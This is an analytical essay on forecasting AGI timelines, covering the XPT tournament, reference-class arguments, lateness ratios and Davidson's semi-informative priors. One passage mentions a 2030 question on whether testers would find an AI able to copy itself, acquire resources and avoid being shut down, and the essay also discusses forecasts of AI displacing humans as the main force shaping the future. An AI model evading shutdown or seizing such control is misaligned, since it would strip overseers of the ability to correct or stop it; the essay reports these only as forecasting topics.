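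The argument for shortening AGI timelines is that the people who expected AGI late also expected the steps toward it late, and those steps came sooner than they predicted. If someone expects a journey to take ten hours but reaches the halfway town in two, they should lower their estimate for the whole trip.

Nobody knows whether mathematics is halfway. Researchers build benchmarks from problems whose answers a computer can check, and models may improve fastest on those problems. Williams suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky sees the same proof as the warning sign people had named in advance for dangerously advanced AI. The proof alone can't settle which of them is right, because both expected a machine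 capable of it to be very good at mathematics.

There is also a problem of arithmetic. If AGI requires many abilities, it arrives with the *last* of them. Imagine ten abilities that forecasters all expect in ten years. Nine arrive in three years and the tenth takes twenty. The average lateness ratio is

(9 × 0.3 + 1 × 2) ÷ 10 = 0.47

so forecasters look far too pessimistic, yet the whole set has taken twice as long as they said. The low correlation in the 2022 survey makes this worse, because experts can't reliably say which ability will come last.

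How much AI's slowest-developing ability delays AGI depends on how AGI is defined. AI Impacts' definition requires machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than people, so being unable to fold laundry would be enough to delay it. LEAP's definition requires 90% of the useful tasks in mostly non-physical jobs, which excludes laundry and allows for some failures. The early results in text, code and mathematics are much better evidence for AGI in LEAP's sense than in AI Impacts'.

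The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between XPT forecasters' accuracy on the 38 early questions and their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100, so the early results don't favor any particular view of long-run risk. This is only weak evidence about timelines, because the institute compared accuracy with views on risk, not with dates for AGI. The questions also covered energy and weapons, so a person could score well overall while misjudging AI badly.

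More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

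## Whether AI forecasters cited the fast cases

Participants in the XPT had to explain their forecasts in writing, and the published quotations about AI timelines don't mention flight, the COVID-19 vaccines, AlphaFold or smartphones. They don't mention fusion or Hyperloop either. When the forecasters argued from history, they mostly used the history of AI, which they knew contained both late and early arrivals.

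### The tournament and its dates for AI

Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI or on other dangers such as nuclear weapons and disease. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups of their own type, and then argued in mixed groups of superforecasters and experts before forecasting again. Each team also wrote a rationale summarising the main arguments its members had made. The organisers gave prizes for good rationales, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

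Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so for the long-run questions the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's answers and rewarded those who came closest. This method, called *reciprocal scoring*, gives people a reason to take distant questions seriously, but it also directs their attention to what other forecasters believe.

One question was when "advanced AI" would first exist, defined as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to catch it out, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Another was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

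| Group | Median date for advanced AI | 90% range | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 2046 | 2029 to 2100 | 46% | 87% |

The AI experts' figures are rough, since only nine of them answered the first question and five the second.

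The superforecasters' dates depended heavily on the wording of the question. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. AGI was defined this time as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change. About 26% of them put the chance at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed with a statement that AGI would arise within 50 years. Hadshar calls these views inconsistent. The statement didn't include the definition, which may explain some of the gap.

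### What the teams wrote

Hadshar sorts the teams' arguments into those for shorter and longer timelines, and quotes rationales from nine teams, numbered 336 to 344, in footnotes. The teams' main technical disagreement was over whether scaling, which means improving AI by giving it more computing power and data, could lead to AGI without another theoretical breakthrough.

The argument that AI has been overhyped before also comes up repeatedly, and Team 341 traced much of its internal disagreement to it. A few members expected advanced AI within a decade because the models of the previous year or two were impressive. Others took what the team called the long view, that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years without allowing for the obstacles.

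Two teams cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil's failed predictions as examples. Team 341 instead named him among the people worth deferring to, because he had spent so long on the subject. Team 340 wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had a record of extreme optimism, and that readers should treat their forecasts, like all expert forecasts, with some skepticism.

Team 337 came closest to making the reply. It wrote that past predictions about today's technology had generally been much too optimistic about the pace of progress, but stressed that "this is not always the case", which is the weak form of the reply. The team gave examples of overly optimistic predictions, including Kurzweil's for 2019, but the quotation includes no examples of the exceptions.

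On the Bostrom question, the same team used the rule to support the lower forecasts among its members, which were close to 0% for 2030, 15 to 40% for 2050 and about 70% for 2100. If the members who made them had already discounted the promoters' claims, using the rule counted the same evidence twice.

Other teams cited AI advances that came sooner than expected. Team 343 wrote that researchers had often set tasks that seemed impossible and achieved them within a decade or two. It also wrote that progress on specific tasks had often outrun expert predictions, but that this was not the same as AGI. Team 341 noted that new text and image models were better than most people had imagined. In Hadshar's companion post on AI risk, team 344 listed four recent AI systems and said that most researchers ten years earlier would have thought them very unlikely by 2022.

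The table counts a team if any quotation in either post makes the point.

| Evidence in the quotation | Teams |
|---|---|
| Past forecasts about AI were too optimistic | 336, 337, 340, 341 |
| AI progressed faster than people had expected | 341, 343, 344 |
| Forecasts about technology in general were too optimistic | 337 |
| Flight, vaccines, AlphaFold or smartphones arrived early | None |

Even this small tally requires judgement. Team 342 reported an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky deserved little weight because of his record of incorrect predictions. If that counts as past optimism about AI, the first row has five teams, more than half of those quoted.

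Some of the quotations about AI risk, from less than two years after the first COVID-19 vaccines, mention the pandemic. Team 337 used it to show how much harm disrupted supply chains can do. Team 342 thought that AI might make it easier to develop countermeasures to biological weapons, but that producing vaccines at scale would take time. Neither team mentioned that the COVID-19 vaccines had arrived early.

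Some teams may have taken other technologies into account indirectly. Team 341 cited several AI timelines collected by the writer Holden Karnofsky. One, called "semi-informative priors", gave an 8% chance by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. That method takes an outside view, which sets aside most of the details of AI research and relies on how often comparable research efforts have succeeded. A forecaster who gave it weight was therefore using the history of other fields, even without naming any of them.

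Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalls that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments (a commenter quotes his remarks under Hadshar's post on AI risk). He found their view easy to understand, because anyone going by news headlines would think AI had been overhyped for 75 years and had always looked about 30 years away. He thought the field had recently switched from overstating its progress to understating it, and he admitted that such a switch would be unusual. Examples of other technologies that arrived earlier than forecast might have helped him argue that a field's past hype doesn't settle what happens next, though they couldn't have shown that AI had made the switch.

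### The sceptics and the concerned group in 2023

In April and May 2023, the tournament's organisers ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, argued with 11 people concerned about AI, online and in video calls, for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

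Their main subject was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median probability moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. But both groups agreed that very capable AI was likely this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work, and the concerned group gave 88%.

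The two groups disagreed far more about what would follow. The median date by which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

The sceptics expected slow change for several reasons. They thought AI dangerous enough to cause extinction would require fundamental breakthroughs and much better robots, and that developers would underestimate how long the work would take. Some expected a "long tail" of important tasks that still required people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also thought companies and consumers would be slow to adopt what developers produced. One sceptic, under the alias Blake, pointed out that people often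 predict that an old technology will disappear and then keep using it.

Another, under the alias Ash, proposed a rule of thumb that if a substantially new technology is going to be widely available in 2030, "the consumer market should have started already". By this rule, Ash thought virtual reality might be widely available by 2030, but robots able to do human-level tasks would not.

Smartphones fit Ash's rule well, because people had been buying them for years before they became common. The COVID-19 vaccines don't fit it, because no company had an mRNA vaccine on the market a year before millions of people received one. Governments bought the doses and gave them away, so there was hardly any consumer market. The rule seems reasonable for products that people choose and pay for, but less so when a government treats the need for a technology as an emergency.

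Most of these arguments concern adoption, so they are little help in predicting when AI will first match people across most cognitive work. The sceptics seem to have distinguished adoption from capability, since they forecast powerful AI before 2100 and its dominance centuries later.

The concerned group could have argued that the sceptics' reference class contained too many slow technologies and added some fast ones, but in the quoted arguments they mostly question the method. One participant, Pascal (also an alias), argued that base rates are not very helpful if AGI is so transformative that the economy grows 15% a year. Another, Wesley, said that different reference classes lead to different starting probabilities, which should at least cast doubt on very confident ones.

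Pascal's objection applies to fast cases as much as to slow ones. If AGI is too unusual for past technologies to be a guide, the Wright brothers are no more relevant than fusion power. Wesley's objection is more moderate and supports a wider range of dates. It is also compatible with citing fast cases, because adding flight or the vaccines to a reference class is one way to test how much the starting probability depends on which technologies are included.

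The concerned group did use one class of historical cases. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, these participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, whereas the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Both groups relied on the past, but the concerned group's cases were about danger and don't help estimate when AGI will arrive.

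At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. None of the answers they quote mentions flight, the COVID-19 vaccines, AlphaFold or smartphones, and neither do the sceptics' quoted remarks on robots, development delays and slow adoption. Blake cited Y2K, the feared computer failures of 1 January 2000, as a warning against elaborate disaster theories.

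The sceptics knew that AI had been progressing faster than forecast, so they didn't predict late dates for AI's dominance simply because they were unaware of this. Three of them listed the fast progress among the other side's best arguments, and one, alias James, added that there was reason to expect it to continue.

The sceptics also put little weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, and said that real-world evidence would change their minds. A record of technologies that arrived early is at least real-world evidence, but it might not have changed their minds much, since the near-term event they would have learned most from about the risk was whether other superforecasters changed theirs.

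Dan Mayland and Benjamin Todd, who forecast later, also argued from the details of AI and of the question, but two people are far too few to represent the LEAP panel.

### Writers who do cite the fast cases

Essayists cite the fast cases much more freely. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called Simon Newcomb's case against flight a "failure of nerve", in which an expert has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. He called Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy a "failure of imagination", because the decisive fact was still undiscovered. He concluded that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Clarke also expected machines to become more intelligent than people.

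Clarke's distinction is useful for AI timelines. The forecasters who predicted in May 2020 that a COVID-19 vaccine would arrive later than it did had most of the relevant facts, so their mistake was closer to a failure of nerve. If AGI needs only more computing power and data, a forecaster who puts it in the 2080s may be making the same mistake. But if it needs an idea that nobody has had, being bolder won't help forecasters predict the date. The XPT teams were arguing about this when they disagreed over scaling, and the histories of flight and fission can't show which is true of AGI.

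Yudkowsky uses the same two technologies in his 2017 essay on fire alarms to argue that people shouldn't wait for general agreement that AGI is near before preparing for it. He doesn't conclude that AGI is near.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell's essay *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) among its references, though that doesn't mean any of the researchers surveyed had the essay in mind. Russell observes that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the day after Rutherford's "moonshine" speech. He concludes that an authority may dismiss something only hours before someone has the idea that proves the authority wrong, and that even a small chance of disaster from AI therefore deserves attention.

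The hours measure only how long it took Szilard to have the idea. Building a reactor took years more, and a forecaster who learned of the idea in 1933 could not have estimated that time from how quickly the idea came.

None of these writers uses the cases to calculate a date for AGI. They make the weak form of the reply, that experts' confidence is a poor reason to rule out an early arrival. The XPT superforecasters could have agreed and kept their forecasts, because they hadn't ruled out an early arrival.

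### What a proper count would need

A proper count would need the full texts, because Hadshar's posts contain only selections. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, puts the tournament's discussions at millions of words. The main report alone runs to 754 pages, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A selection can easily miss an argument that people made only a few times. Suppose teams mentioned fast cases five times, and each mention had a one in ten chance of appearing in the published quotations. The chance that none appeared would be

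0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Someone then has to decide what counts as a citation. In the quotations on AI risk, a search for "vaccine" finds team 342's remark about slow production. "Alpha" finds AlphaCode, a program that writes software, and "protein" finds a discussion of tiny machines that an AI might build as weapons. "Nuclear" finds many passages about war. None of these is a fast-arrival case. A search for names would also miss team 337's "this is not always the case", which makes the point without an example.

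A coding scheme should therefore record whether the writer names a technology, whether it arrived earlier or later than forecast, whose forecast that was, and whether the writer uses it to argue for an earlier date, a later date or a wider range. Two people should code the texts separately and compare results, since the trouble over team 342 shows how soon coders have to rely on judgement.

The count of fast cases should also be compared with a total, and the best one is probably the number of times a team used any past technology to support a date. Zero mentions of fast cases would suggest a selective use of history if the same texts discussed twenty slow technologies, but would be much less striking if they rarely discussed other technologies. The quotations about timelines seem to fit the latter description. They include two general remarks that technology forecasts tend to be too optimistic,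 but the specific failed forecasts in them are almost all about AI.

The number of independent texts matters too. Nine teams are few, even if someone reads everything they wrote. If each team had a 28% chance of citing a fast case, all nine would still fail to do so about one time in twenty, since

(1 − 0.28)⁹ ≈ 0.05

If a complete search found no citations of fast cases, it could therefore show that most teams did not cite them, but a quarter of similar teams might still do so. Counting individual participants would give a larger sample, but participants who read one another's comments are not independent.

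Even complete texts would not record everything the forecasters thought. A team's rationale covers the main arguments of its discussion, so it could omit a point that one member made briefly. Many members also wrote little. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, and one participant recalls that colleagues' notes often seemed hastily written. In the 2023 project, participants spent no more than ten minutes on each of 33 short forecasts, so the organisers didn't collect detailed reasons for them.

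Prizes for persuasive writing could distort the record. A participant might leave out flight because it sounds like a cliché, or include it because it makes a good story, without changing the forecast.

Hadshar set out to summarise the main arguments, so if several teams had relied on flight or the vaccines, the summary would probably have mentioned at least one of those cases. Their absence is fairly good evidence that the fast cases were not a leading argument in the XPT's discussion of timelines. It is much weaker evidence that nobody thought of them, or that the forecasts left out the possibility of a similarly fast arrival.

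The forecast dates are a better guide to that possibility. The superforecasters' median for advanced AI was 38 years away, and the early end of their 90% range was 13 years away. Arrival at that early end would give a lateness ratio of 13/38, or about 0.34, which is lower than the ratio for most of the vaccine forecasts. The superforecasters gave about a 5% chance to an arrival at least that early, whether or not any of them had historical cases such as aeroplanes in mind.

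## Would counting the fast cases change AGI timelines?

If a simple model gives the fast cases as much weight as the large studies support, the chance of AGI within ten years more than doubles, but the median date moves only about three years earlier. How late one expects the other technologies to arrive matters more. People also disagree about whether AGI belongs in the same class as these technologies.

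### A mixture of early and late technologies

In an invented example, AI's promoters say that AGI is ten years away. A forecaster thinks that most promoted technologies belong to a late class with a median lateness ratio of 3, which would mean a wait of 30 years, and that others belong to an early class with a median ratio of 0.5, which would mean five years. Within each class the ratios follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.7, which puts about two thirds of cases within a factor of two of the median.

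If the forecaster gives the early class a weight of w, the chance that AGI arrives within t years is

P(t) = (1 − w) × Φ((ln(t/10) − ln 3) / 0.7) + w × Φ((ln(t/10) − ln 0.5) / 0.7)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For ten years, the late class gives a chance of 5.8% and the early class 83.9%. With no weight on the early class, the forecaster therefore has a median wait of 30 years and a 6% chance of AGI within ten. With 20% weight, the chance within ten years is

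0.8 × 0.058 + 0.2 × 0.839 ≈ 21%

and the median wait is about 24 years. The short-range chance more than triples while the median falls by only a fifth, because the late class puts so little probability on the first ten years that even a small early class dominates them. Halving the median to 15 years takes a weight of about 43%.

The large studies suggested that roughly one forecast event in ten happens with a ratio below 0.7, with 4% and 20% as plausible limits. That share isn't quite the same as w. In this model about 68% of the early class has a ratio below 0.7, and so does about 2% of the late class. To get 10% overall, we need

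0.019 × (1 − w) + 0.685 × w = 0.10

which gives w ≈ 12%. The table does the same for the other shares.

| Share of technologies with a ratio below 0.7 | Weight on the early class | Median wait | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 30 years | 6% |
| 4% (low estimate from the studies) | 3% | 29 years | 8% |
| 10% (best estimate) | 12% | 27 years | 15% |
| 15% | 20% | 24 years | 21% |
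| 20% (high estimate) | 27% | 22 years | 27% |
| 31% | 43% | 15 years | 40% |

So the base rates don't come close to halving the median. Only the 43% figure from the generous reading of Fye and colleagues' results would, and that reading assumes every technology in the sample eventually arrived. That figure would put the median at about nine years, sooner than the promoters say.

The example is more sensitive to the late class than to the early one. Even with no early class, lowering the late class's median ratio from 3 to 2 would give a median wait of 20 years and a 16% chance of arrival within ten years. A ratio of 3 may be too pessimistic. In Mullins's data, about 46% of the forecasts had come true after 1.3 times the forecast wait, whereas this model, with 12% weight on the early class, gives only 21%. Her forecasts came from fairly careful institutions and many were about population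 or energy, so AGI's promoters could easily do worse. Still, people who argue about whether to count fast cases like the Wright brothers may disagree far more about how much to discount everyone else's forecasts.

There is also the question of whose forecast the early technologies beat. A ratio of 0.5 matches the vaccine experts' and AlQuraishi's errors, but those people weren't promoters. The promoters of the COVID-19 vaccines were roughly right about when one would exist and too optimistic about deliveries. Suppose the early class ran 20% late by its promoters' dates, which is a ratio of 1.2. Giving it 20% weight would then produce a median of about 26 years and a 13% chance within ten. (H. G. Wells was an enthusiast, and flight still beat his date, so 1.2 isn't obviously right either.)

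The calculation is different for a forecaster who starts from a skeptic's date, such as the XPT superforecasters' median of 2060 for advanced AI. A lognormal curve fitted to their 90% range gives about a 28% chance of a ratio below 0.7, which means arrival by about 2049. That is more than the high estimate in the table. The comparison is rough, because events should beat a median date half the time, and most forecasts in the large studies were made with more than 50% confidence. But it's hard to argue from the base rate that these forecasters left too little room for an early arrival. The better argument against their date comes from AI's own record, where their median estimates have been too late.

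### Davidson's calculation from years of failure

The lateness ratio can be applied only to an existing forecast. Tom Davidson (2021) avoided this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* by asking what someone should believe if they knew only how long researchers had been trying, without success, to build AGI. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. One XPT team cited his result.

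The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from a short record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to it. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(n + 2). If each year since 1956 counts as one try, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Unfortunately, it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten.

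Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, p. This amounts to imagining one success in 1/p tries before the record begins. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is

1 / (1/p + n)

To get the chance over the next m years, we multiply together the yearly chances of failing and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

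With n = 66, for the years from 1956 to 2022, and m = 14, which runs to 2036, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 14/379, or about 4%, if p is 1/300. If p is 1/50, the chance is 14/129, or about 11%. Someone who thinks AGI resembles the fast cases might want to use the higher value of p, which nearly triples the chance.

But the fast cases aren't especially fast under this method. A p of 1/50 means even odds of success within the first 49 years of serious effort, counted from when people begin trying, not from when somebody makes a forecast. Protein structure prediction took 48 years from Christian Anfinsen's argument that the sequence determines the shape. The mRNA vaccines took about 30 years from the first animal experiments, and flight took 94 years from George Cayley's confident prediction. Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually reached, and the median time was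 75 years.

Those are all successes, and a list that included fields still trying would look slower. Davidson allows for this by assuming a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which gives 1/300. The 1/50 is his optimistic estimate from the same class. He also considers three other classes:

- Other transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If each had a high yearly chance, we should expect several to arrive every decade, so p should be below 1/100 and perhaps below 1/300.
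- Developments that transformed work and society. Counting two of these in history puts p below 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year.

He calls all four arguments fairly weak and favours a p between 1/1000 and 1/100. The mathematical conjectures had the best data, though he thought them the least relevant to AGI. The rate at which they were resolved now looks like a reason to doubt the whole method. AI resolved two of the most famous open problems in mathematics within three months in 2026, and a steady yearly chance poorly describes a field that has just acquired a much better tool.

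The formula helps answer one argument for late AGI, that the field has been failing for 70 years. If the yearly chance of success, p, started at 1/300, 66 years of failure lower it only to 1/366, because someone who expected a project to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. If p started at 1/50, it drops much further, to 1/116, but is still higher than in the first case. Davidson concludes that a person who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have thought AGI extremely hard before anyone tried to build it.

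The result also depends heavily on what counts as a try. Davidson can count percentage increases in researchers' total work, or in the computing power used to train the largest systems, instead of years. Both were growing quickly, so many more tries fit into the same period. With his central value of p, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if he counts years, 8% if he counts researchers' work and 15% if he counts computing power. If p is high and the count starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, the three figures are 12%, 25% and 28%. His overall estimate, made at the end of 2020, was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

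The formula doesn't account for what AI can do. It counts each year without AGI as another failure, so someone who had used the calendar-year version since the end of 2020, with p at 1/300, would have lowered the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370 by the end of 2026. Over those six years, AI went from writing simple programs to helping an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, the November 2026 result that Williams reported.

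Davidson acknowledges this and lists other weaknesses. The method can't express a belief that AGI will probably come between 2050 and 2070, because it spreads probability fairly evenly over the tries. It is also insensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI. A commenter under *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post explaining the method, calls it useless, arguing that there is no clear "first trial" whose chance anyone could estimate. Davidson argues that the tries needn't be real, because they are a way to build a distribution over how much total effort AGI takes. Models in which researchers must complete several steps in order also gave similar answers after the first few decades. This defence answers the objection that the tries are unrealistic better than it explains how to choose p.

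### Which class AGI belongs to

Both calculations assume the forecaster has already chosen the classes. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing them the *reference class problem*. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people attending paid. Ten of the 1,000 were Boy Scouts, and nine of them paid. Three were Canadians, and two of them paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we go by the whole crowd, 10% if we go by the Boy Scouts and 33% if we go by the Canadians. Nobody else there was both Canadian and a Boy Scout, so there is no data on anyone else in the group that fits him best.

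Like Alfred, AGI belongs to several classes. It is a heavily promoted technology, a computing technology, the goal of a 70-year-old research field and, on some views, the arrival of a more intelligent species. These classes have very different records.

People have argued about this for over twenty years. On a mailing list in 2005, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. He thought the method worked only when someone could look up the last dozen attempts at much the same thing. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that one could at least collect predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and count how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what that class would show when he chose it, and asked why he shouldn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson answered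 that detailed reasoning about a single case is so often bad that even a crude comparison usually improves on it.

Yudkowsky later called the problem "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. One opponent had grouped the idea of an AI-driven transformation with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Hanson had grouped the transformation with the great accelerations in growth, such as farming and industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the first human designs. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that it had resembled the class they chose.

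He accepts the outside view for homework because a new student's assignment is similar to past ones, where students who expected to finish ten days early repeatedly finished one day early. Flight, vaccines and phones are clearly not similar enough to supply a base rate by this standard, so they are only analogies. But the same is true of fusion, Hyperloop and expert systems, so anyone who excludes the fast cases for this reason also has to stop discounting AGI forecasts for hype.

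In the comments, Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion, and Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't. Hanson described the inside and outside views as a continuum, and he cared about how well past use had tested the concepts in an argument. That standard is sensible, but it doesn't determine which reference class to use either. Hanson himself has used different classes for different questions. In undated notes from AI Impacts, he puts AI at least a century away, partly because the current boom looks to him like the earlier ones. This is consistent with his use of growth accelerations, which concern what happens once AI arrives rather than when it will arrive.

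(One can also refuse to pick a technology and extrapolate technology as a whole. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams did this in the 1900s. He started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended it to human thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.)

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the term "outside view" makes these problems worse. In *Taboo "Outside View"* he lists things he has heard people call an outside view, including trend extrapolation, deference to surveys, averaging several methods, and the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. The rest get undeserved credibility from the good reputation of that method. He would like people to say which method they mean, and to use the word *analogy* when the cases are few or the resemblance is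 loose.

A reviewer of the post replied that misuse is a weak reason to abandon a useful distinction, and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Another commenter still found it helpful to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the moderate version very sensible but stood by his own version.

His criticism applies to both sides of the argument about hype. Someone who doubles a promoter's date because "things take longer than people expect" is correcting for a bias by intuition, unless they have data on how much longer, and anyone who answers with the Wright brothers is making an analogy. The share of early arrivals in Mullins's data, however, comes from an actual reference class.

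"AI as Normal Technology", a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, groups AI with electricity, computers and the internet, whose effects took decades. It argues that the slowest stages are those that involve people and organisations. Of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, most rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. A newer tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

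On this view, a self-driving car can't learn the way a chess program does, by playing itself for a few hours, because every mistake on the road is dangerous. Developers also have to learn about each industry separately, because much of what workers know isn't written down. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Their argument is therefore no reason to leave out flight or AlphaFold when forecasting what AI will be able to do.

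The vaccines are a fair test of their claim that safety-critical products are always slow to develop and adopt. A strictly regulated product went from a genetic sequence to over 100 million fully vaccinated Americans in less than sixteen months. But regulators could judge it by one large trial with a clear result, and governments paid for it in an emergency. An AI that diagnoses patients or drafts legal filings has no equivalent of the 170 infections that decided Pfizer's trial. So the vaccines show that "always" is too strong, but they are weak evidence that such AI will be developed and adopted quickly.

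A more serious reason to exclude the fast cases is that each had a narrow goal. Flying a mile or predicting a protein's shape is one achievement, while AGI requires a great many, so the fast cases are poor models for AGI. But narrowness doesn't explain why they came early, because driving a car is also a fairly narrow goal, and the executives who promised self-driving cars were far too optimistic. A sceptic who excludes AlphaFold as too narrow should exclude self-driving cars too.

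The strongest reason to include the fast cases is the base rate of one in ten, which nobody chose by looking for surprises. Forecasters who use this rate have already counted technologies of this kind. Famous examples such as flight or the iPhone add almost nothing to it, and adding them separately counts them twice.

Roth and Tolbert offer a partial solution. They show that if two models make many predictions and disagree about a large share of them, both can't stay consistent with the evidence. We can collect the cases where the models disagree, see what happened, and correct whichever was wrong. AGI arrives only once, so we can't do this for AGI itself, but we can do it for AI milestones. A rule that discounts every AI forecast and a rule that extends trends disagree about dozens of them. Among those milestones, the discount did badly for mathematics and written tests but well for driverless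 cars and folding laundry. So a single discount for all of AI is probably wrong, and the right one depends on how much physical work a person's definition of AGI includes.

*The Outside View isn’t magic*, a post on the same dispute, suggests ending reference class tennis by finding a model with enough variables and data that nobody needs the classes any more. For AGI, that would take a model of how much computing power, or what else, is enough, and no one has one.

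### What has moved forecasters

The clearest shifts in timelines since 2022 have followed AI results. The median date in AI Impacts' surveys moved 13 years earlier after ChatGPT came out. Before that, the XPT teams had noted that other people's forecasts were moving earlier. One of those people was Ajeya Cotra, who had modeled when there would be enough computing power for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Hadshar records that Cotra's median date went from 2050 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022.

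Argument alone has moved forecasters much less. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the XPT barely moved either the specialists or the superforecasters toward the other side, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Within the groups, however, Hadshar found that the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could have caused that increase. The superforecasters may have converged because they pooled their evidence, or simply because they moved toward the group.

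The 2023 study recorded participants' reasons for changing their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, but not for changing their estimates of when AGI would arrive. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates of catastrophe. Three of them said that governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected, and one of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. This shows that a historical base rate can change a forecaster's mind, though this one concerned extinctions rather than technology.

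Participants in that study also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would be expected to narrow a typical disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If direct evidence about dangerous AI would change these people's views so little, a list of technologies that arrived faster than forecast would probably change them even less.

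No published experiment seems to have tested whether seeing a list of technologies that arrived earlier than forecast changes people's AGI timelines. A simple experiment would be to ask forecasters for an AGI timeline, show one group technologies that came early, another group technologies that came late, and a third group a random sample, and then ask again. Researchers should include a few questions that resolve within a year, so they can check whether the lists make forecasts more accurate or only change them.

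The closest evidence comes from studies of planning that Yudkowsky describes in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. People who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before. When researchers asked about similar tasks in the past, the students correctly answered "one day", so they knew their record but hadn't used it. Perhaps AI forecasters also know that some technologies came early but don't think of it unless someone asks. However, the aeroplane resembles AGI far less than a student's last essay resembles the next one, so remembering such cases may help forecasters less.

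An experiment of this kind could easily miss a real effect if it measured only the median forecast. In the mixture example, the base rates moved the median from 30 years to 27. If people's medians vary by about a factor of two either way, researchers would need over 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small, though they would need fewer if they compared each person's answers before and after. The base rates also raised the chance of AGI within ten years from 6% to 15%, which should be easier to detect.

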